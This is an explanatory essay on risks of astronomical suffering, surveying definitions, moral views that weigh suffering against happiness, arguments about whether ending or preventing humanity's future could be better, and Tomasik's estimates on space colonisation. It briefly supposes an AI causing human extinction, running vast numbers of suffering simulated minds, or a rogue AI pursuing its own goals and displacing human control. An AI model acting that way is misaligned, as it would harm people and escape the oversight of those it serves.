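# Reducing risks of astronomical suffering: cooperation between value systems and the case against acting alone

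## What s-risks are and which views of value are at issue

Risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks, are risks of events that would cause a significant amount of suffering even compared with all the suffering expected in the future. The term comes from a small literature on how people alive now might affect the very distant future. Most writers on that subject have worried about human extinction, but those who write about s-risks worry about futures in which humanity, or something it has built, survives and spreads, and vast numbers of beings suffer.

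Much of the concern comes from the prospect of settling space. A civilisation spread over many planets, or one that ran sentient minds on computers, could contain far more beings than have ever lived on Earth. Even if only a small share of them lived in misery, the total suffering would be enormous. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor made this case in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), and described the Center as the only research organisation so far to focus mainly on s-risks. They credit Brian Tomasik, who wrote on the subject in 2013, with essentially coining the term.

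### Two definitions

An s-risk was originally defined as a risk of suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". MichaelA (2020) records in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* that Max Daniel used this wording in a 2017 talk and that the Center repeated it in December 2019, warning that it might soon change.

The early definition compares future suffering with the fixed amount in Earth's past, but the suffering in a large civilisation grows with its population. A galaxy full of flourishing people who get occasional headaches would therefore count as an s-risk if there were enough headaches. Gloor used this case in a 2022 comment on MichaelA's essay to explain why the Center had dropped the old wording. Readers took the label to mean that the whole galaxy ought never to exist, which nobody had intended, and many found that off-putting.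 The label also covered things that even the people most concerned with suffering would not spend time on, so s-risks in general began to look unimportant.

The later definition, now in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, requires suffering that is significant relative to expected future suffering. That total includes only "action-relevant" suffering, meaning suffering that somebody could influence. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) points out that the expansion of the universe limits how much of space anyone can reach. If the total included suffering beyond that limit, a large enough amount of it would make every preventable catastrophe look trivial.

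The new wording makes most sense if it compares the future with an event to the future without it, and measures the difference against the expected total of suffering. Asking only how much the event would raise that total would fail for a terrible event that is almost certain, since the total already includes it and would hardly rise when it occurred. The wording also means that an event can stop being an s-risk merely because people come to think some worse event more likely. That is odd in a description of the event itself, but tolerable in a definition meant for setting priorities. Not everyone has adopted the new wording. Baumann, in a text updated in 2022, still requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's, and so does not count present-day factory farming as an s-risk.

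### How s-risks differ from existential risks

Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one whose outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Althaus and Gloor, in their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, use an example to distinguish s-risks from existential risks. In a future that already contains 10^35 happy individuals, an event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. Althaus and Gloor call this event an s-risk because the unhappy beings outnumber all the humans who have ever lived by a factor of about a hundred trillion. But there are still ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one, and civilisation keeps almost all of its potential. The event is therefore not an existential risk, except in the weak sense that the 10^25 unhappy beings might have been happy too.

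The example fits the early definition better than the later one. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a future with 10^35 unhappy beings alone adds 10^32 to the expected number. The 10^25 in the example are then one ten-millionth of the total, which few people would call significant. The distinction still holds under the later definition, since a future could contain an amount of suffering that is large by any forecast and still contain far more happiness.

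A dead and empty universe would be an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk, because it would contain no suffering. Some futures fit both categories. MichaelA gives the example of an AI that causes human extinction and then runs huge numbers of detailed simulations with sentient beings in them. How much the categories overlap depends partly on one's values, because what counts as lost "potential" is a value judgement. For someone who thinks a good future must be nearly free of suffering, almost every s-risk is also an existential risk. The definition of existential catastrophe is itself unsettled. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys rival definitions, and one open question is whether to define the loss in terms of potential or expected value.

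### Three ways it could happen

Baumann sorts s-risks by their cause. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a by-product of the most efficient way to achieve some goal. An advanced AI system might cause one by running great numbers of simulated minds to learn how people behave. An agential s-risk involves intended harm. For example, a sadistic ruler with powerful technology could torture on a scale that no past tyrant could manage. A natural s-risk occurs without a powerful agent. One example would be animals on many planets going hungry, falling ill and eating one another as they do on Earth.

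The boundaries between these types of s-risk depend on who causes the suffering and how. If humans carried wildlife to other planets while making them habitable, the animals' suffering would be incidental rather than natural, although the hunger and disease would be the same as in nature. Baumann considers natural s-risks the least worrying because astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere. He presents all the scenarios as informed guesses. A medieval scholar could not have foreseen the atomic bomb, and the s-risks we can describe today may likewise be a small fraction of the total.

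### Expected suffering

To weigh a remote catastrophe against today's suffering, Baumann (2017) multiplies the scope of a risk by its probability. The total expected suffering in the future is the sum of these products over all the ways the future could go.

Suppose there are only two possible futures. In the first, with a probability of 99 per cent, people stay on Earth and 10 billion beings suffer severely. In the second, with a probability of 1 per cent, civilisation spreads through space and 10^15 beings suffer just as severely. Counting each sufferer as one unit:

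- Earth-bound future: 0.99 × 10 billion = 9.9 billion
- Spacefaring future: 0.01 × 1,000,000 billion = 10,000 billion
- Expected suffering: about 10,010 billion

The unlikely future accounts for 99.9 per cent of the total. Abolishing all suffering in the Earth-bound future would lower the total by 9.9 billion. Shifting a tenth of a percentage point of probability from the unlikely future to the Earth-bound one would lower it by about 1,000 billion, a hundred times as much. This is why people who care most about suffering and reason in terms of expected value tend to work on the worst outcomes, even when they think them improbable.

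A well-known weakness of the method is that, when the stakes are large enough, even a tiny probability dominates the sum, and most people distrust such arguments. Baumann accepts this worry but denies that it applies here, because s-risks could come about in many unrelated ways. Twenty independent routes with a 1 per cent chance each give about an 18 per cent chance that at least one of them happens. This figure depends on the routes being independent. If all twenty require large-scale space settlement, for example, none of them can happen without it. Still, the argument needs only a probability that is not negligible, and Baumann notes that one can believe this and also think a future free of suffering quite possible.

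### Views about suffering and happiness

Everything so far has counted suffering alone. Whether a future is good or bad overall depends on what else counts, and for how much.

Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that give foremost priority to reducing suffering. In *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, Knutsson and Vinding (2024) say that views can be suffering-focused to different degrees and that the usual concern is severe suffering rather than discomfort. In giving their own reasons, they focus on the victim, arguing that a person in agony may judge that nothing could make up for it, or may be in no state to consent to it on anyone else's behalf. They also argue that failing to create a happy being has no victim.

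Negative utilitarianism is the simplest suffering-focused view. Its adherents hold that the best outcome is the one with the least suffering, and that no amount of happiness can offset suffering. They disagree about how to add suffering up. If all suffering counts toward a single total, enough pinpricks outweigh a torture. To avoid this, some adherents give extreme suffering priority over milder suffering. Knutsson and Vinding describe a weaker form, in which happiness has moral weight but reducing suffering generally matters more.

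Other suffering-focused views do not rest on consequences alone. Some combine a duty to minimise suffering with rights that protect life and autonomy. In 1979 the philosopher Ohlsson proposed an absolute ban on benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable when doing so would mean someone else's death or unbearable suffering. A person can therefore hold that suffering comes first and that killing is wrong, which is relevant to the old charge that anyone who wants to minimise suffering must want to destroy the world.

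Classical utilitarians subtract total suffering from total happiness, giving equal amounts of each the same weight. They therefore consider a large, flourishing civilisation a very great good, and DiGiovanni notes in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that, on their view, securing it can take priority over preventing s-risks if those are improbable enough. DiGiovanni also describes an intermediate view, the Asymmetry, on which creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. Someone who accepts it may care as much about making existing people happy as about relieving their pain, yet see no gain in filling galaxies with new happy people.

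### Exchange rates

Much of the disagreement between value systems is about the exchange rate, which is how much happiness is required to outweigh a given amount of suffering. One value system might require one unit of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering (1:1), while another might require a thousand (1:1,000).

In a population of 10 billion where 99 per cent of beings have one unit of happiness each and 1 per cent have one unit of suffering each, there are 9.9 billion units of happiness and 0.1 billion of suffering. If a unit of suffering counts as much as a unit of happiness (a rate of 1:1), the population is worth 9.9 − 0.1 = 9.8 billion. If it counts 1,000 times as much (1:1,000), the total is 9.9 − 100 = −90.1 billion, and it would have been better if none of these beings had existed. Two people who use these different rates can reach opposite conclusions while agreeing on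 every fact about the population. The total is zero at 1:99 and negative at any rate that gives suffering more weight.

| Outcome (billions of units) | Rate 1:1 | Rate 1:1,000 | Negative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population as described | +9.8 | −90.1 | −0.1 |
| The same population, with its suffering relieved | +9.9 | +9.9 | 0 |
| No population | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A strict negative utilitarian has no exchange rate between happiness and suffering, because on this view no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering. A negative utilitarian would therefore not welcome the future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones. Someone who weighs suffering a thousand times as heavily as happiness still would, because 10^28 happy beings are enough to outweigh the unhappy ones at that rate.

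These sums require a common unit for happiness and suffering, which nobody has. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor concede that the comparison involves subjective judgement, and they adopt the convention that extreme happiness is roughly as good as extreme suffering is bad. Two people who seem to disagree about the future may therefore only be using different units.

According to Althaus and Gloor, work against extinction is positive by a person's own values only if they expect a ratio of happiness to suffering greater than their exchange rate. Some prominent effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible through evidence and reasoning, privately put the expected ratio at 1,000,000 to 1. Althaus and Gloor think this is far too high, though they accept that the ratio is above one and plausibly quite a bit above it. Someone with an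 exchange rate of 1:1,000 should want humanity to survive if the optimists are right, but survival is bad in expectation by that person's values if the true ratio is 50 to 1.

A moral view does not by itself settle what to do, so writers on s-risks use a second pair of terms for what a view recommends in practice. A value system is downside-focused if, given what is known about the world, it mainly recommends preventing bad futures, and upside-focused if it mainly recommends securing very good ones. Negative utilitarians are downside-focused whatever the facts. Classical utilitarians are usually upside-focused, but one who believed that utopia requires many things to go right, and that the worst futures are comparatively easy to avoid, would have reason to be downside-focused.

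All three judges in the table above prefer the second outcome to the first. Two of them would also prefer no population to the first outcome, but the third would count that as a loss of 9.8 billion. Can people with such different values work together toward a shared aim? And what happens if some of them, convinced that the future will be bad, act alone to prevent it?

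## From 1958: the objection that reducing suffering means destroying the world

The suspicion that people who prioritize reducing suffering must want to end the world is much older than the literature on s-risks. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, the philosopher Karl Popper suggested replacing the utilitarian slogan, the greatest happiness for the greatest number, with a more modest demand for the least avoidable suffering for all. The best-known version of the suspicion comes from R. N. Smart's 1958 reply to Popper, *Negative Utilitarianism*, which gave the principle its name and asked what would follow from taking it literally.

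Suppose a ruler can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If the ruler does nothing, the people now alive will certainly suffer a little before they die of natural causes. Destroying them would prevent that suffering and cause none, so anyone who aims only at the least suffering must conclude that the ruler has a duty to do it. Smart took it for granted that we would call the act wicked. A utilitarian who also counts happiness can explain why, since the victims would lose all the happiness ahead of them. Smart also concluded that, on the negative principle, painlessly murdering a single person would benefit the victim, and mourning the death would be irrational.

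Popper had also proposed two other principles, to tolerate the tolerant and to resist tyranny. A ruler who kills everybody is presumably a tyrant, so the second would rule out destroying the world. Smart replied that we resist even kindly tyrants because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, which can't happen if everyone is dead. If the principles did conflict, he thought, anyone serious about suffering would have to put reducing it first. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a person who holds three principles need not give the same one priority in every case.

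Smart meant his "benevolent world-exploder" as an absurdity, but some nineteenth-century pessimists had seriously defended similar ideas. Moynihan (2020), in *Solve suffering by blowing up the universe?*, begins the secular history with Arthur Schopenhauer, who in 1819 urged people to stop having children and accepted that humanity would die out. In 1869 Eduard von Hartmann objected that another self-conscious species would eventually evolve and the misery would start again. He concluded that intelligent beings had a duty to abolish the whole universe. Moynihan criticizes Hartmann for confusing ending suffering with ending sufferers, when one could try to remove the causes of pain instead.

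### Ord's version and the reply

The objection reached the effective altruism movement through the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* in 2013 for friends tempted by negative utilitarianism. He repeats Smart's argument and adds that a strict negative utilitarian would support destroying the world even by violent means, because this would cause little suffering compared with everyday life. Most people want humanity to continue because they see positive value in it, and a strict negative utilitarian cannot give that reason.

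Ord distinguishes four versions of the view. On the absolute version, happiness counts for nothing. On the lexical version, happiness counts, but no amount of it outweighs any suffering, so preventing a single thorn prick would justify removing nearly all the joy from a utopia. The threshold version gives this priority only to sufficiently terrible suffering, and the weak version uses an exchange rate that gives suffering more weight than happiness. Ord's main argument applies to all four. People accept some pain for greater happiness, as when they train at a gym or stay hungry to see the end of a film. If everyone wanted to accept five units of suffering to gain ten of happiness, a view that weighs suffering heavily enough would forbid it, even though everyone would be better off.

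Ord says he objects only to negative utilitarianism's asymmetry between suffering and happiness, not to its utilitarian part. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, replies in *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* that the duty to destroy the world depends on the part he doesn't dispute, the consequentialist rule that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. This is a good answer for suffering-focused views that also recognise rights, but it doesn't help strict negative utilitarians, because they accept the consequentialist rule too.

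Popper himself was not a negative utilitarian. According to Ord, Popper granted that Smart's conclusion would follow if his principle were a criterion of right action, but said he had offered it only as a rule of thumb for public policy. The Center for Reducing Suffering disputes that it was only a rule of thumb, since Popper called the fight against suffering a duty, but agrees that he was not a utilitarian. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, had used the world-exploder argument himself, but he too wrote, in a chapter also called *Negative utilitarianism*, that readers should be charitable and not ascribe the doctrine to Popper.

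### The parallel objection to traditional utilitarianism

Another defence open to strict negative utilitarians is that their utilitarian critics face a similar objection. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) makes this case against classical utilitarianism, which it calls traditional utilitarianism. That view judges outcomes by total happiness minus total suffering, and gives no separate protection to the people who happen to exist. If someone could kill them all painlessly and replace them with slightly happier beings, the total would rise, so on this view the killing would be right.

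Some invented numbers show where the two theories part:

| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present population lives on | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Nobody exists | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly happier beings replace everyone | 101 | 10 | 91 |
| Far more beings replace everyone | 300 | 150 | 150 |

The negative utilitarian prefers the second row, while the traditional utilitarian prefers the last, in which everyone now alive has died and there is fifteen times as much suffering as before. Traditional utilitarianism implies that we should replace even a paradise with 100 units of happiness and no suffering if the new one would have 101. Knutsson quotes the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who wrote in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly because of this replacement argument. The argument has hardly appeared in academic work since,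 though writers have continued to cite Smart.

A traditional utilitarian might answer that their theory at least approves of killing everyone in fewer situations. Knutsson replies that nobody has said how to count situations, and that in some, like the last row of the table, only the traditional theory approves. Smart's ruler does seem to need less knowledge than the replacer. The ruler needs to know only that people will suffer a little if they live, which is close to certain, while the replacer must be sure that the newcomers will do better. But Smart gets this near-certainty by considering only the people now alive. If animals, later species and the rest of the universe also count, the ruler has to make a difficult forecast too.

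Knutsson goes further and finds the traditional utilitarian's killing more objectionable than the negative utilitarian's. We often accept killing that prevents something worse, such as putting down an injured animal or shooting a man about to murder someone, whereas creating extra happiness seems a poor reason to kill anyone. That contrast is real, but the examples do not fit Smart's case very well, because most of the people the ruler would kill are neither in agony nor about to murder anyone.

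Some utilitarians say that a good person should cultivate a firm disposition against killing and not calculate case by case. Both classical and negative utilitarians can say this, but their theories still imply that killing everyone would be right in the imagined case. The parallel therefore holds in the most important respect, since both theories treat people as places where well-being occurs and permit killing when it produces the best total. Gustafsson (2022), a critic of negative utilitarianism, grants in *Against negative utilitarianism* that many of the usual counterexamples have analogues for the classical view and so do little to decide between the two. He looks instead for new counterexamples that have no analogue. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* contends that these have analogues too, and worse ones.

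However, Knutsson's conclusion is only about how traditional and negative utilitarianism compare. It gives a utilitarian no reason to prefer the traditional theory, but someone who believes that killing innocent people is wrong regardless of its effect on total welfare can reject both theories.

### Would you create the world you decline to end?

One can also accept the objection's claim about imaginary worlds and argue that it is less terrible than it sounds. Ajantaival (2022) does this for what he calls minimalist views, on which an outcome is better the less it contains of something bad, such as suffering. On these views no world can be better than an empty one, but a world full of perfectly untroubled lives is equally good because it also contains no suffering. Ajantaival therefore thinks it is misleading and needlessly divisive to present emptiness as the ideal of people who hold such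 views, since they could just as consistently aim for a paradise that almost everyone would welcome.

Adding one trivial pain to a paradise of any size breaks the tie, and the empty world then ranks higher. Ajantaival accepts this, and tries to weaken our resistance to it with a reversal test, a method for detecting irrational attachment to the way things are. Suppose Bob opposes giving pain relief to patients who lack it. If he would not take it away from the same patients if they already had it, he is probably just favouring the status quo.

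To apply the test to a whole world, Ajantaival replaces the question of whether to end it with the question of whether to create it:

- In the original choice, you can end a world at a certain moment or let it continue.
- In the reversed choice, nothing exists at that moment, and you can create a world identical to the one that would have continued, or leave things empty.

For a consequentialist, deciding whether to let a world continue is the same choice as deciding whether to create it, since the outcomes are the same. Ajantaival also assumes that the chooser lives outside the world and that its inhabitants do not affect one another, so nobody's death leaves anyone grieving. Someone who would let a world continue but would not create it is inconsistent by consequentialist standards.

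The test is fair, but it does not favour either side. Many people would gladly create a near-perfect paradise with one pinprick in it. They pass the test, and their answer counts against minimalism. The reversal also removes the killing, which is what made Smart's ruler look wicked. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill people, but not wrong to refrain from creating them, holds a moral view rather than a status quo bias. Ajantaival sets that view aside at the start by assuming that only outcomes matter, and only as people experience them.

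Under those assumptions, he has strong objections to rival views. Views on which happiness can offset suffering imply that a world of perfect contentment, without pain or pleasure, that lasts for ever is worse than a large enough paradise of intense bliss that ends in a hell, however large the hell. They also imply that if the happiness and suffering in a world exactly balance, it is better to end that world than to add one more pinprick.

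### Suffering that nothing can counterbalance

One need not start as a negative utilitarian to arrive at a conclusion like Smart's. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives one from two claims that many people would accept:

- Some number of lives of torture is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- However many excellent lives we add to a population, adding enough bad lives along with them makes things worse overall, even if each is only slightly bad.

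He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the ranking is transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it.

The proof first shows that one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Suppose it were no worse than, say, a million of them. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two million slightly bad ones, and the same reasoning would apply to any number of tortured lives, which contradicts the first claim. By the second claim, for any number of excellent lives, some number of slightly bad lives outweighs them. A single tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives, so no number of excellent lives can make up for one life of torture. This is Ord's threshold version, stated for whole lives.

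Someone in the future will almost certainly live such a life, so it would seem better if nobody were ever born again. Mogensen considers this less damaging than Smart's objection to negative utilitarianism. The threshold might lie at suffering so extreme that we could doubt whether anyone will ever reach it. The conclusion also only ranks outcomes, which doesn't settle what anyone ought to do, and we may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that do not depend on how populations compare.

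He does not endorse the conclusion, but it is hard to avoid. If we give up the assumption that all populations are comparable, we still get a weaker result, that perhaps ten billion tortured lives are needed to outweigh everything good. One estimate of the expected number of future people is 10^28, and ten billion is only one in 10^18 of them. Denying one of the two starting claims is more promising. We could accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony, or that some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones. Both options are uncomfortable, though the second may be easier to accept for anyone who wants humanity to survive.

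### Pettigrew and the risk-averse longtermist

Mogensen's argument gives extreme suffering a special status, but the argument in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) does not. The longtermists it addresses hold that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and make it a good one. Pettigrew grants them a theory of value that weighs pleasure and pain equally, and changes only the rule for choosing under uncertainty.

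The usual rule is to maximise expected utility, which works like expected suffering but counts the good in each outcome as well as the bad. Pettigrew uses a rule that the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, risk-weighted expected utility. Order the outcomes from worst to best, with values u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Start with the worst, and add each step up multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

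u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and likewise for the rest. If r(p) is p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p, good outcomes that may not happen count for less, and the person is averse to risk. Pettigrew mostly uses r(p) = p^1.5.

His example is a birdwatcher who gets equal pleasure from each new species. She is sure to see 49 at one nature reserve and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. The expected number at the second is 50, so under the usual rule she should go there. With r(p) = p^1.5, an even chance has a weight of about 0.35, so the gamble is worth about 35 species to her. She therefore takes the certain 49, which hardly looks irrational.

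Pettigrew then treats human survival as a gamble of the same sort. His unit is one year of life at an extraordinary level of pleasure. The table applies both rules to his figures, with the contributions in billions of units:

| Future | Value in units | Probability | Contribution, usual rule | Contribution, risk-averse rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | +100,000 | +316 |
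| Middling | 10^11 | about 99% | +99 | +98 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | −1,000 | −1,500 |
| Total | | | about +99,100 | about −1,090 |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, and under the usual rule it makes up most of the total. Risk aversion cuts its weight to about a three-hundredth of its probability and raises the weight of the miserable future by half. The total then falls below zero, while certain extinction would be worth slightly more than zero. Pettigrew compares two imaginary charities, one that makes extinction a little less likely and one that makes it a little more likely. On this reasoning, a risk-averse donor ought to support the second.

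Pettigrew reports that this ranking holds whatever the probability of extinction. It depends heavily, though, on how improbable the happy future is. If we keep the ratio of a hundred to one but raise the two probabilities to 1 per cent and 1 in 10,000, the weights become 0.001 and 0.00015, and the same risk-averse person wants humanity to survive. Pettigrew also concedes that adding value to the happy future can reverse the result. If things such as art and science have a worth beyond the pleasure they give, and nothing in the miserable future is bad in a corresponding way, making the happy future about two and a half times as valuable is enough. A slightly more risk-averse person would still prefer extinction even if the happy future were eight times as valuable.

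One can also reject the rule and hold, as most longtermists do, that moral choices should maximise expected value. Anyone who takes this view has to explain why caution is permissible in the birdwatcher's choices about birds but not in choices about the fate of humanity.

Pettigrew also makes a stronger claim, that even people who do not mind risk should choose as if they did. He imagines a climber leading a roped party who must decide for everyone whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. If three of the eight would rather turn back, he thinks the leader should turn back, because decisions that could harm other people should give extra weight to the cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, offer a simpler explanation of the climbing case, that the leader should not expose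 people to serious harm without their consent. They add that our choices affect who will exist, and therefore which attitudes to risk there will be to respect. Suppose a couple can have either a cautious child whose life is a gamble or a bold child whose life will certainly be satisfactory. Whichever child they have, respecting that child's attitude to risk implies that they should have had the other.

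Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, finds a related fault. Respecting people's attitudes to risk seems to mean working out how good a gamble is for each person, given that person's own attitude, and then combining the results. But if someone will exist in only some of the possible futures, there is no fact about how good the whole gamble is for them, and this is true of almost everyone in Pettigrew's long futures. I think these replies defeat the stronger claim. They don't affect the weaker one, because someone who is risk-averse themselves can reach the result without relying on anyone else's attitude.

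The reply most relevant to s-risks, from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, accepts the risk aversion. They point out that if we fear a long miserable future, we can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, shifting a given amount of probability from the miserable future to the middling or happy ones is better than shifting it to extinction. Pettigrew leaves this option out of his main comparison. When he lets both charities spend part of their money on improving the future, their ranking depends on exactly how risk-averse the donor is. He reaches no verdict, and hopes only that people will think harder about risk in moral decisions.

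### An empty world and an attempt to bring one about

All of these arguments compare outcomes specified in advance. Smart's ruler, for example, knows that the destruction will be instant, painless and complete. Ajantaival separates this hypothetical comparison from the practical question of whether anyone should try to empty the real world. He says that, on minimalist views, an empty world is better than any world with suffering in it, but that no one should try to bring one about.

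These answers are consistent. "An empty world would be better" implies "someone should bring it about" only if the better outcome always determines what is right, and many people who give priority to suffering reject that assumption. A strict negative utilitarian accepts it, but still has to judge an attempt by all its possible consequences, including failure, other people's reactions, and suffering that would continue elsewhere or arise later. Such a person can agree with Smart about what the ruler should do and still hold that every real attempt would be wrong, as long as real attempts would increase expected suffering.

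## 2011 to 2013: first estimates of whether space colonisation would add suffering

In practice, how much suffering humanity's survival would bring depends mostly on whether people, or machines they build, settle space and on what they do there. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, gave an early estimate of about 70 per cent for the chance that colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents. He revised the essay several times, mostly in 2012 and 2013 and last in 2019, so the current text includes later thoughts.

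The figure covers only suffering, not happiness, which Tomasik thinks colonisation would plausibly increase as well. It also does not account for any bargain between people who fear colonisation and people who want it. He later gave a separate estimate, slightly below 50 per cent, of the probability that colonisation would create more suffering than happiness, as a typical classical utilitarian would measure them.

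### Where the suffering would come from

Settlers might take wildlife to planets they had made habitable, or send microbes to lifeless worlds in the hope that ecosystems would evolve there. Sandberg observes in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos* that sending microbes, known as directed panspermia, could produce enormous happiness but also astronomical suffering. Most wild animals die soon after birth, often painfully. However, Tomasik suspects that making planets habitable will hardly matter, because it would take thousands of years. He expects machines as intelligent as humans within a few hundred years at most, and they would not need habitable planets.

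Computers could hold far more suffering than planets. A civilisation with the energy of whole stars might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet to learn what aliens are like, or simulate a war in enough detail that the simulated soldiers felt pain. Suffering might also occur in software that nobody intended to be a mind. Some programs learn from rewards and penalties, and Tomasik thinks parts of a large system might work enough like pain in a brain to count as suffering. He calls these suffering subroutines, and fears their owners would run them anyway for profit or power. He also allows for sources of suffering no one has thought of yet.

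Colonisation could also reduce suffering, but Tomasik finds an opposing effect at least as strong for most of the ways it might do so. His most general argument is that a spacefaring civilisation could support more suffering because it could use far more energy. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Suppose a civilisation used all of that output for computing, and each unit of energy supported a thousandth as much suffering as a unit reaching Earth does today. There would still be about two million times as much suffering as now. The argument fails if almost none of the computing is sentient, and nobody knows whether that is likely.

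Tomasik argues that our descendants might well not stop expanding if it turned out to be a mistake, which weakens the case for humanity surviving to learn more. He thinks most people who discovered a vast new source of computing power would use it to run more minds, some of which would suffer terribly. He allows that some discoveries might only help, such as learning that ordinary physical processes involve suffering and finding an easy way to change them. He gives about a 10 per cent chance that, after enough reflection, he would take such a broad view of what can suffer.

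The 70 per cent figure is a judgement, not the result of a model. In his later *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, Tomasik gives 72 per cent and warns that most of the numbers there are quick guesses. The figure also doesn't measure how much worse or better things would get. Colonisation cannot remove more suffering than would otherwise exist, but there is no comparable limit on how much it could add. Someone much more hopeful than Tomasik could therefore still share his worry. For example, if a bad outcome added ten units of suffering and a good one removed one, a 20 per cent chance of the bad outcome would raise expected suffering by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units.

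*Omelas and Space Colonization* (Tomasik, 2013) illustrates the moral side of this worry with a story by Ursula K. Le Guin about a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Tomasik argued that anyone who finds that bargain repugnant should reconsider supporting colonisation, which risks immense suffering for the sake of a promised utopia. The comparison is imperfect because a spacefaring civilisation could at least try to be happy without making anyone suffer, which the city in the story cannot do.

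### Would aliens be worse?

If humans don't colonise space, another species may settle the same region. Tomasik considers whether this would justify humans settling it first. He thinks it plausible that humans are more compassionate than the average civilisation, partly because parental care and trade have made us more empathetic than most animals, though he admits that people tend to prefer the morals they grew up with. For the sake of argument, he gives colonisation under human values a score of −0.5 and colonisation by aliens a score of −1.

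Let P be the probability that aliens will come if humans do not. Staying at home then has an expected score of −P. Colonising scores −0.5, so it is better if P > 0.5.

But human values might not control what Earth sends out. Competition could wear them away, or a rogue AI, one that pursues its own goals whatever people want, could replace us. Let Q be the probability of losing control in some such way, and suppose the result is as bad as alien colonisation. The expected score for colonising is then

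−1 × Q − 0.5 × (1 − Q)

With Q at 0.5, this is −0.5 − 0.25 = −0.75, so colonising is better only if P > 0.75. Tomasik thinks Q may well be higher than 0.5. In general, the threshold for P is (1 + Q)/2, so it would be 0.9 if Q were 0.8.

A rogue AI might also be much better or much worse than the average alien civilisation. Tomasik therefore gives this outcome its own score, H, and assumes that aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to such an AI. The expected scores become:

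- Humans colonise: H × Q − 0.5 × (1 − Q)
- Humans stay at home: P × [H × Q − 1 × (1 − Q)]

If Q is 0.5, we can double both scores to remove the halves, and colonising is better when H − 0.5 > P × (H − 1). For any H of zero or below, H − 1 is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality:

P > (H − 0.5)/(H − 1)

| H, score for a rogue AI | Expected score if humans colonise | Expected score if aliens colonise | P must exceed |
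|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.75 | 0.67 |
| −1 | −0.75 | −1.00 | 0.75 |
| −2 | −1.25 | −1.50 | 0.83 |
| −5 | −2.75 | −3.00 | 0.92 |
| −10 | −5.25 | −5.50 | 0.95 |

Humans do better than aliens by 0.25 in every row, because their greater compassion matters only when they keep control. As rogue AI gets worse, that fixed advantage becomes small compared with the harm either species might do. When H is −10, human colonisation is worth the risk only if aliens are at least 95 per cent likely to take our place.

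These results all depend on an invented score of −0.5 for humans. If the score were −0.1, the threshold in the row where H is −1 would fall from 0.75 to 0.55. If it were −1.2, no value of P could justify colonising. Tomasik takes that possibility seriously too, because people would tend to simulate minds like their own, which are the most likely to suffer in ways we recognise.

He found it hard to defend a value of P above 75 per cent, since we see no sign of aliens. In his later list, Tomasik gives a 67 per cent probability to the explanation that planets like Earth are rare. Later evidence has not settled the matter. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) cites a search for galaxies glowing with the waste heat of a giant civilisation, which found no obvious cases. However, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) presents a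 model in which expanding civilisations already occupy a third to a half of the universe, on average, when a new one appears. In that model, we would not see them because they expand so fast that their light arrives only shortly before they do. If that is right, P may be close to 1, and human colonisation comes out ahead in every row of the table.

Estimates that draw on models by Finnveden (2019) and Cook (2022) vary widely with the method used. If we reason as though exact copies of us elsewhere in the universe will choose as we do, the estimates imply that other civilisations would eventually take 64 or 84 per cent of the resources humanity left unclaimed. Without that assumption, the figures are at most 1 and 50 per cent. Only the 84 per cent estimate is above the 75 per cent threshold. Tomasik noted that such links between distant decisions could also favour restraint, because if we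 stayed at home, aliens who reason as we do might be slightly more likely to do the same. He expected this effect to be weak.

### Stopping colonisation and preventing catastrophes

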